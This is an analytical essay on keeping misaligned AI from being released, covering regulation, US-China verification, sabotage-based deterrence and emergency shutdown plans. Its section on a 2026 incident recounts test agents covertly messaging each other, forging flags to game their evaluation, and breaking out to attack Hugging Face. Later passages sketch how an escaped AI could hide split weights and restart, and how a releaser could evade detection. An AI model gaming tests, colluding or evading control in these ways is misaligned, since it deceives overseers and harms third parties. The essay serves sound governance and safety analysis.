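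Current rules cover such uses unevenly. The accord applies to training as well as deployment, but it is voluntary. SB 53 covers internal use, but the developer writes its own plan. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades its overseers. Those are the most important cases for a misaligned model, but the company has considerable discretion in deciding when they arise.

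### Amodei's plan

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing and letting the government block risky training. The plan would also place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

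The evaluators would see more than an ordinary auditor, who usually sees only what the company chooses to show. With an employee's access, they could read internal messages in which engineers say that a model worries them, and they would also see models the company never sells. Because the government could stop a training run, it could act before there was a finished model for anyone to release or steal.

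Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would give evaluators time to examine the model before it could pass on its faults or interfere with its successor's training. Two such waits in a year would take four to six months, close to the whole lead the best commercial models have over open-weight ones. Amodei opposes a general pause. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

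David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't. Compliance does have fixed costs, so a $10 million evaluation would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion, but 10% for one that earned $100 million. The private rulebook that companies agreed on in August gave those companies a more obvious advantage.

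The rest of Amodei's plan is harder to explain as self-interest. The power to block training and the enforced wait would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could also protect small companies by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. Whatever the company's motives, a legislature can judge each rule by whether it would stop a dangerous release, and remove the parts that only keep competitors out.

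### What if the government wants the release?

National rules bind only the companies that a government can reach. Suppose five developers hold a dangerous AI, each with a 1% chance per year of releasing it. Without rules, the chance of a release within ten years is 39%. If three of the developers are in a country whose rules prevent every release, the chance falls to 18%, all of it from the other two.

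The government might also order a release itself. If it had a 2% chance per year of forcing one of the three companies to release the AI, the ten-year risk would be 33%. Above about 3% a year, government control would be worse than leaving the three companies alone. But the use of export controls against Anthropic suggests that a government may be able to pressure companies even without a new law that lets it block releases. Such a law might then add little to the danger, and it could limit how officials use the power they already have.

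The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say over the government's most important AI systems, loosely as the Senate has over senior appointments. It also points out that a president depends on soldiers and civil servants who have values of their own. If AI replaces them, fewer people could refuse an order. Similarly, a developer's order to release a model would meet less resistance if AI agents ran the data centre.

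In June, Amodei also suggested limits on the state, which Ojha lists in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*: restrictions on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections and safeguards around the government's use of AI. Most of these would protect citizens from a government whose AI does what it is told. They would do less about a government that releases a misaligned AI because it wrongly thinks the AI is safe or fears that a rival will release one first.

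Requiring Congress's consent comes closer to dealing with that case, because a second institution would have to agree. The requirement would need to cover orders to private companies as well as the government's own systems, and a president who claimed an emergency might act before Congress could meet. Congress would also need its own source of evidence, because officials like those in the earlier example, who reported the engineers' 40% risk as 18%, would give Congress the lower figure too. Evaluators inside the companies could give Congress the engineers' figure, but only if the law let them report to it directly.

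## Can rival states stop one another from releasing a dangerous AI?

A national law can't stop a foreign government from releasing an AI. A state that fears this could agree with its rival that neither will release a dangerous model, and then verify that the rival complies. Or it could threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Training a model takes months, but a government can connect a finished one to the internet or a weapons system within minutes, before an inspector or missile could arrive. An agreement or threat therefore has to take effect before anyone gives the order to release the model, unless something physical makes the order slow to carry out.

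### What the parties would have to check

To verify such an agreement, each side would need to know which models the other is training, where it stores the weights, and where it is running the models. Training is the easiest of these to notice because it keeps thousands of expensive chips busy for months, while the weights are the hardest to track because they are only a file.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey possible verification methods. They imagine the United States and China checking each other, each willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They aim to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, but don't expect to make it impossible. They leave open how to punish a violation, and they assume that governments want an agreement about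 as badly as America wanted security after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and it is hard to tell from outside which contain AI chips. Spies or unusual electricity use might reveal a site with more than 50,000 chips, but a state could spread the same chips across many ordinary-looking buildings.

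The simplest way to track chips is to have inspectors count them. Each state declares where its chips are, and inspectors visit, count a random sample and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Nuclear weapons treaties provide a precedent for such close monitoring, and governments could start immediately if they were willing to admit the inspectors. Old chips would be harder to track, since companies had already sold millions by 2024 and no central register covered them. New ones are easier because fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips.

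A chip could also prove its location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could move the chip and have another device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough to resist a leading state were at least two years away. A sealed device that could be added to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to install. Two years later, chipmakers still did not promise protection against physical attacks, according to the draft SL5 standard.

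### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model. A data centre can record every job and show that its chips had no time left for anything else. Inspectors then check the record by rerunning some of the jobs.

Suppose a site disguises a forbidden training run as 100 ordinary jobs, and inspectors re-run a random 1% of all recorded jobs. They have a 63% chance of picking at least one of the false jobs. If the run is large enough to need 1,000 false jobs, the inspectors are practically certain to pick one. But re-running a job requires its code and data, which companies and governments guard closely. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them, and developing one would take years.

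The record may also be misleading even if every job on it is real. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run might use 50% more computation than its size suggests. A state could falsely claim to have done this and use the spare third of the chips' time for something else.

Inspectors could avoid most of these difficulties by limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model across many chips means exchanging enormous amounts of data, while sending text answers takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could still be used to answer customers' questions, but they couldn't train a large model together efficiently. The scheme would need only small changes to existing technology, plus cameras to make sure nobody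 added a faster cable. Inspectors would not have to see any code.

Inspectors may also want proof that a state is running the same model they tested. A protected area inside the chip could produce a short digital fingerprint of the weights and code, which would change if anyone altered either. Scher and Thiergart thought this was one to four years away. Even if it worked, the test results could be wrong, because a developer might deliberately make the model perform badly, or the model might deliberately do so itself.

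Some of the best ways to detect violations are much less technical. Inspectors could interview engineers, and governments could protect people who report violations. A whistleblower can reveal that a minister has asked for a secret copy of the weights, which inspectors could not learn by counting chips.

| Method | What it helps to show | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Declared chips have stayed where they were | Now, if inspectors have access |
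| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything that employees know | Now, if employees feel safe enough to talk |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups are not training a large model together | Soon, using existing technology |
| Chips that prove their location | Declared chips have not moved far | Years, mainly because of weak hardware security |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The site's record of its work is true | Years, because both sides must trust the data centre |
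| Fingerprinting the model in use | Inspectors tested the same model | Years against a state attacker |

Most methods in the survey fall into the slower group. Scher and Thiergart still think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. A government that refuses inspectors that access would have to wait for the technology.

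### Why a hidden copy is harder to find than a hidden training run

Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors have accounted for 99% of them. A training run that needs 50,000 chips for three months would take fifteen months on the 10,000 missing chips, even if they worked together perfectly. The inspectors would have over a year to notice. But if one copy of a finished model needs eight chips, the missing chips could run 1,250 copies at once, as soon as someone installed the weights. One copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it could spread.

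The most promising near-term limit on training, which is to give groups of chips slow links to the outside, also does little to stop someone from running a released AI. A group of 128 chips limited this way is bad at training a model jointly with other groups, but it has far more memory than it needs to run one copy of a large model. The slow links would delay copying the weights over the network, but someone could carry them in on a drive.

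Rival states may not notice a hidden model even when it is in use. If a state used a powerful AI throughout its economy, outsiders would see signs of it and could often test the products. But Scher and Thiergart note that AI research and cyber operations, two of the uses a state would most want, are hard to observe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly warns that some checks would miss large deployments that outsiders can't see, including those for hacking, disinformation or unsafe research.

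To monitor every copy of a model, inspectors have to know where all the copies are and check that each has the agreed safeguards. Scher and Thiergart mainly suggest keeping the weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and watching those closely. The security would have to work against the data centre's owner, who controls the building, the staff and possibly the police. Inspectors would need to be there from the start of training, because if they arrived later they could not rule out that someone had already made a copy.

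### Making a release slower

An inspector who visits once a month, on a random day, will discover a release about two weeks after it happens, on average. Cameras and sensors could reduce the delay to minutes, but inspectors would still learn of the release too late to prevent it.

A technical lock on the model could prevent a release, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart mention designs in which only certain chips can decrypt a model's weights, or in which a chip needs an operating licence from an international regulator. They also speculate about a model with a small but essential part that runs only in a monitored data centre. Two rival states could each hold one of two keys that a model needs to run. A leader who wanted to release it would then have to get the rival's permission or break the lock.

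A state would have to break a lock like this before it could release the AI, which would give the other state time to respond. If engineers needed a month to get through the tamper-resistant casing, and sensors reported the attempt on the first day, the other state would have most of a month. No such lock exists for a large model, and states would be reluctant to use one because it would let each switch off the other's most valuable AI during a crisis. It also wouldn't prevent the release of copies kept outside the lock.

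### What governments had agreed by December 2026

US-China diplomacy had produced much less than this. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

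Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

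In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick message might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But sending such a message would be voluntary, and a government that released an AI on purpose might prefer to say nothing.

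Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way to check this. Checking would be hard, since a missile looks the same whether an officer studied the AI's recommendation for an hour or approved it in a second.

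The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has more members but no stronger obligations. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

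| Measure | Does it include verification? | Does it limit releases? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No |
| US-China understanding on military decisions | None that either side has described | Only by ruling out major military action without a human |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal | It calls for independent oversight, but no framework exists yet | Not yet decided |

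None of these gave one government the right to inspect another's data centres, and none required a government to keep a dangerous model contained. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to limiting release, but it would still let a state use a misaligned AI for weapons research, or have the AI design a military plan that an officer then approved without understanding.

Analysts did not expect much more soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. The dialogue could still lead to inspections, because officials who have compared safety tests would find it easier to negotiate them later. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according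 to the AP's report on the September summit, which ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is relevant here because an AI incident could easily turn into a military crisis.

### Deterring a rival with sabotage

Some people doubt that an agreement would hold without a threat behind it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that militaries want the very abilities a treaty would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

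It starts with a state that learns its rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, the state may not survive. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate the state completely. Both outcomes are intolerable, so the state has a reason to wreck the project whether or not it thinks the AI is misaligned. It can do this in stages:

1. Its spies read the developer's messages and find out what the project depends on.
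2. It sabotages the project secretly. Hackers can corrupt the training data or weights, and a bribed insider can make the finished model disappointing. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.
3. If that fails, it attacks openly through computer networks, for example by disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. It bombs the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
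5. In the worst case, it threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every powerful state expects this response, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this standoff already exists by default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. To make it safer, they want states to tell each other how they would escalate, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities. They also expect the threat of sabotage to help governments obtain inspections. A state that doesn't want its ordinary chatbots sabotaged has good reason to let foreign inspectors confirm what they are.

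Sabotage works while an AI is still being trained. Spies have plenty of time to notice a project that takes a year, and a cyberattack can ruin months of work. The rival's leaders also don't have to accept that their AI is dangerous, only that somebody will attack it.

### How likely is it to work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using the example of an American project that worries China. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then attack and delay the project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would respond by backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

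Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, but they help show where the theory could fail. China might not notice in time, since many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. It might also expect to catch up quickly and see no reason to attack. The 25% estimate is for slowing the development of an AI, and deterring a government that already has a finished one is harder.

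Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. A government won't hold back unless it is confident that its rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack, and that the attack would either work or lead to total war. There are historical reasons to doubt such threats. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did.

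### Red lines and secrecy

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence requires clear red lines that the other side can monitor. But a government could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deal with this by discussing in advance which projects are destabilising and how they would respond. Delaney adds that a vague threat can still deter, as when Russian pilots near NATO airspace don't know exactly what would get them shot down, and that a state can show where its limit is by starting with a small act of sabotage. These replies are reasonable for a training project that lasts a year but weaker for a release, because a government may release an AI gradually, by checking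 less and less of what it does, which may leave rivals no obvious moment to object.

Rival states also need to see each other's progress. A state that can't tell whether a rival's training run has succeeded may attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. The security that protects a state's model weights may hide its progress too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that security must be strong enough to keep the AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want developers to reach SL5, the highest security level.

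An intelligence agency that can read a developer's plans or corrupt its AI's weights may also be able to copy the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights among the forms of covert sabotage a state might use. Spying meant to stop one government from releasing a misaligned AI could therefore give a second government its own copy.

Security might improve even if no one wants it to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think deterrence is better than racing, warn that AI could become so good at surveillance that covert sabotage stops working. If cyberattacks failed too, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

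### Hidden and dispersed projects

A government could try to protect its AI project from sabotage by putting the data centre under a mountain or dividing the training among many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. The largest computers would be very hard to cool there, and the builders would have to keep out spies and saboteurs during years of construction. Even if they succeeded, a rival could threaten something else the government valued.

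This answer is fairly good for now, because the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of chips. It is less convincing if training is spread across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to evade an agreement would spread its training widely, and that data centres with around 5,000 chips might be able to contribute. Each site would be easier to hide, and destroying one would slow the project only a little. If better methods also reduce the computation needed, eventually no site will be large enough to see from a satellite.

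### A threatened state may release its AI early

A state with a finished but contained AI might learn that its rival is about to attack. It could wait and risk losing the AI, or release it before the attack.

Threatening to attack a state's AI to prevent its release can make the state willing to accept a greater risk of catastrophe. The state in the earlier worked example values the status quo at 0.8, a successful release at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If no rival threatens it, it should release the AI only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. Suppose losing the AI in an attack would leave it with 0.3, the same as coming second. If it thinks an attack is 50% likely, waiting is worth 0.55, and it should accept a risk of up to 45%. If it thinks an attack is 90% likely, it should accept a risk of up to 65%.

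Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a project nears completion, and a half-trained model may not be worth releasing. They also want each side to know the other's plans for escalation, so that nobody mistakes a small cyberattack for the start of a war. Acting early is the better defence, but it depends on spies recognising the danger in time. If they recognise it late, their state would do better to offer a deal than to attack, such as promising to leave the data centre alone if inspectors could confirm that the AI was still contained.

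### Threats against a finished model

Sabotage that would cripple a training run may do very little to a finished model. Weights are easy to copy, so a government that expected an attack would keep them in several places. Bombing its main data centre would reduce how many copies of the model it could run at once. If the government had a million chips and the attack destroyed 90% of them, the remaining 100,000 could still run 12,500 copies on eight chips each.

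A rival state's attack could cause the release it was meant to prevent. Containing a misaligned AI depends on monitoring computers, network filters and staff who know how to use them. A cyberattack that disabled the computers and filters but left the AI running would remove those safeguards. The attackers probably wouldn't know enough about how the AI was contained to be sure of avoiding this.

A government could instead threaten to punish a release afterwards, with sanctions or a military response. The punishment would not have to come within minutes, and the threat might deter a leader who expected to profit from releasing the AI. But a state would have to survive to carry out the punishment, and there would have to be proof of who was responsible. The threat would probably not deter leaders who thought the AI would soon make them too powerful to punish, and that power is the main reason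 a state would want superintelligence.

Even successful sabotage would only delay a rival's AI project. Delaney counts a delay of six months as success, but Mowshowitz doubts that a few months would achieve much. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and expect states to use it to develop better verification. Delaney agrees that a stable standoff depends on better verification, since each state would otherwise fear that the other was secretly pulling ahead. Only inspections of data centres can reassure both sides that waiting is safe, though states may not accept inspectors without the threat of sabotage.

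### Violators, honest mistakes and outsiders

A state that joins an agreement planning to break it will look for gaps in the inspections. It would have trouble hiding a large training run from inspectors who can count its chips, but it could hide a copy of an existing model much more easily. Deterrence has nearly the same weakness, because a government can't sabotage a copy it doesn't know about. Inspections and deterrence would work better together, since a state has more to fear from being caught if it expects an attack rather than only a diplomatic protest. If the state already has the weights, though, a locked data centre would help only if it held every copy.

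An agreement has a clearer advantage over sabotage when a government wrongly believes that its AI is safe. Foreign evaluators might find the fault, and they would have less reason than the government's own officials to tell its leaders what they want to hear. Even the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help, and neither side would have to give up much. The tests would have to be good enough to find the fault, though, and if both governments relied on the same flawed test, it would falsely reassure both. Sabotage could delay the release without convincing the government that its AI is dangerous. It might even make leaders harder to convince, because they will probably dismiss warnings as propaganda if they hear them only from an enemy that is attacking them.

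A state that has not joined an agreement has no duty to accept inspections. Because few plants make the most advanced chips, the members could still keep the state from buying them, which might prevent it from training a leading model for some years. But it could still run a stolen or published model on the chips it already had. Deterrence doesn't require an agreement, so it is the only one of the two methods that could directly restrain such a state. But its threats are most believable against weak countries, which are unlikely to build a leading AI. The United States and China are the most likely to build one. Neither has signed the Paris Call, and each has nuclear weapons it could use to respond to an attack on its data centres.

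## Could a released AI be stopped?

Defenders could stop a released AI by switching off the running copies and preventing anyone from starting more. Nobody can recall published weights, but they do nothing until somebody runs them. The argument that one uncooperative actor can defeat containment assumes that nobody can undo a release in this way. How hard it would be to stop the AI depends largely on who controls the hardware.

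| How the AI is running | Who could switch it off | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells access and keeps the weights on its own servers | The company | It may not notice the danger, or may not want to lose the income |
| A thief runs a stolen copy on rented chips | The firm that rents out the chips | It has to find out which customer is running the AI |
| A state runs the AI in its own data centres | The state | It wants the AI to keep running |
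| Many people run published weights | Each of them separately | They may live in dozens of countries |

### What a released AI needs

If each copy of an AI needs eight chips, the 10,000 missing chips in the earlier example could run 1,250 copies, whereas 80 chips could run only ten. The scale of the threat therefore depends on access to large data centres. But an AI on a small cluster could still do harm, because one copy can usually run many agents at once. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). If each copy could run 50 agents, an attack of that size would need 14 copies on 112 chips.

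The AI, or somebody helping it, also has to pay for the chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, one copy running on eight chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, and 1,250 copies would cost about $263 million a year. A copy could cover this cost if it found customers who paid it more than $24 an hour for programming. It could also steal money, although banks can freeze accounts and payments leave records.

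Without a network connection, the AI could affect only the people and machines at its own site. A connection would let it act elsewhere but would also create traffic that defenders could detect, although that traffic might look ordinary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed instructions and stolen data through public file-sharing sites and through datasets on Hugging Face's platform, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* explains.

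Finally, the AI needs hosts, meaning people or institutions willing to keep it running. A cloud company that learned what a customer was running could end the contract. But hosts who made money from the AI, or felt sorry for it, might not want to know what they were running.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls kill switches and export controls futile, because most apply only within one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He adds that smaller models can match the leading ones if better software directs their work. The Czech company Aisle, for example, used a smaller model to reproduce the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found.

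Controlling data centres won't help much if small models can do everything large ones can. But finding flaws in software is a narrower task than running an attack for days against a company that is fighting back. Schneier's argument is strong for small published models and much weaker for an AI that needs a rack of expensive chips.

### A plan for regaining control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what governments could do about an AI that nobody controls. The plan covers cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly". No response can help where regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare in advance, making it extremely costly rather than impossible in as many cases as they can.

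The response cuts off the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots that the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but could survive in one region with fewer. The plan sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Measures against an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disrupting one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against it |
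| 1 | Restricting important infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots, acting jointly with other countries |
| 2 | Shutting infrastructure down across the board | Turning off power and production |

Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for an AI that is about to take power from humanity. As a rough rule, the response should do no more damage than the AI would. Suppose cutting a country's networks would cost $200 billion and prevent $10 trillion of damage if the threat were real. On these invented figures, officials should cut them if they think the threat is more than 2% likely to be real. Few governments would shut down the internet at those odds. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders would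 be less afraid to act.

Some losses of control might be accidents in which no AI is working against people, such as when trading systems react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these accidents, like the rules that halt a stock exchange during a crash. If the circuit-breaker fails, the AI should be left disconnected. An AI that resists would look for ways around a fixed rule, so people would have to take each further step deliberately and keep it in force until they were sure the threat had gone.

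The plan doesn't cover how to detect a loss of control or confirm that it is real. Gruetzemacher also accepts that if an AI had spread across several countries, no single country could deal with it without the others' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of detection

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how quickly people would notice an AI acting outside its operators' control. The models escaped during testing, and nobody released them on purpose.

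OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages. Wijk and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. The agents wrongly expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained the flags, and began looking for ways to fool the check.

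*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account, which concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the imagined check worked.

OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
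|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, replaces it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
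| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same attack |

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's models were identified as the source a week after the attack ended and twelve days after the agents returned to the internet.

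Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. Its AI-based security tools connected several weak signals but didn't mark the alert as critical, so nobody called the on-call team right away. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its network.

The attack may have ended partly through luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed these agents, but could not find out what it was. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest and got Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's server they had used as a base.

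The delay would have mattered far more if the agents had been trying to copy themselves. The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and the outside servers only relayed their commands. A one-terabyte model takes about nine days to transfer at 10 megabits per second, so agents with access to the weights and a connection that fast could have sent out a full copy before anyone identified them.

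Detection has improved since. OpenAI says that its newer system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim was made in hindsight, but in September the company's monitors detected another agent's unauthorised message within 15 minutes. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, has documented 44 incidents in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions.

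### Making sure it is gone

An AI that has been switched off could come back when the machines restart, so Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate step, to finish before anyone relaxes the emergency measures. An AI that foresaw a shutdown might split its weights among thousands of home computers and leave behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program found reports that life was returning to normal, it would reassemble the weights and restart the AI. The restarted AI would run very slowly, but it would know why the first attempt had failed.

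Nothing that elaborate has happened, but OpenAI ran into simpler versions of the problem. It cleaned up Artifactory on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on the 7th, but a new message board had appeared by the 8th. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a cryptographic key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to become administrators again. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the main model's family, but it then found another version and shut that down on the 29th. The shutdowns took nine days, even though the jobs were on the company's own machines and the agents were not trying to survive.

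Gruetzemacher discusses a "hunter/killer" AI that would search networks for hidden copies of a released AI and destroy them. It would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, so its owners would have to be very sure that it was aligned. The safest method would be to replace the infected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do that unless the released AI had already come close to destroying humanity.

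### Does losing control require a malfunction?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts incidents by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with hacking tests.

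Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. The loss itself then needs a malfunction as a catalyst. This could be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", which could occur even if researchers had solved alignment.

A deliberate release is a human decision, so it isn't a malfunction in either sense. It still fits their account if the AI is misaligned, because the misalignment is the malfunction and the release gives the AI the resources and permissions that make it dangerous. But someone could also tell a perfectly obedient AI to keep itself running and ignore all later orders, including their own. Nobody would control that AI afterwards, even though it had done what it was told. A malfunction therefore isn't strictly necessary, though most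 of the cases that worry people involve one.

To prevent a loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend choosing carefully where an AI works, limiting the tools it can use, and giving it only the permissions its task requires. These rules are sensible for an operator who wants to stay in control, but someone who releases an AI on purpose makes all three choices and can ignore the advice. If society does become vulnerable, Stix and colleagues want it to hold off the catalyst indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans, but a single uncooperative holder of an AI could defeat that effort.

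### How deliberate release changes the odds

Once OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, it wanted to stop them, and it owned the machines they were running on. Someone who releases an AI on purpose may want it to keep running.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period, just after a capable AI becomes independent, when it still depends on hardware that people can identify. This is the best time to stop it. A person who plans a release can remove that opportunity by preparing several sites in advance, renting them through ordinary companies and paying the bills. The AI would then look like any other large customer to the cloud provider.

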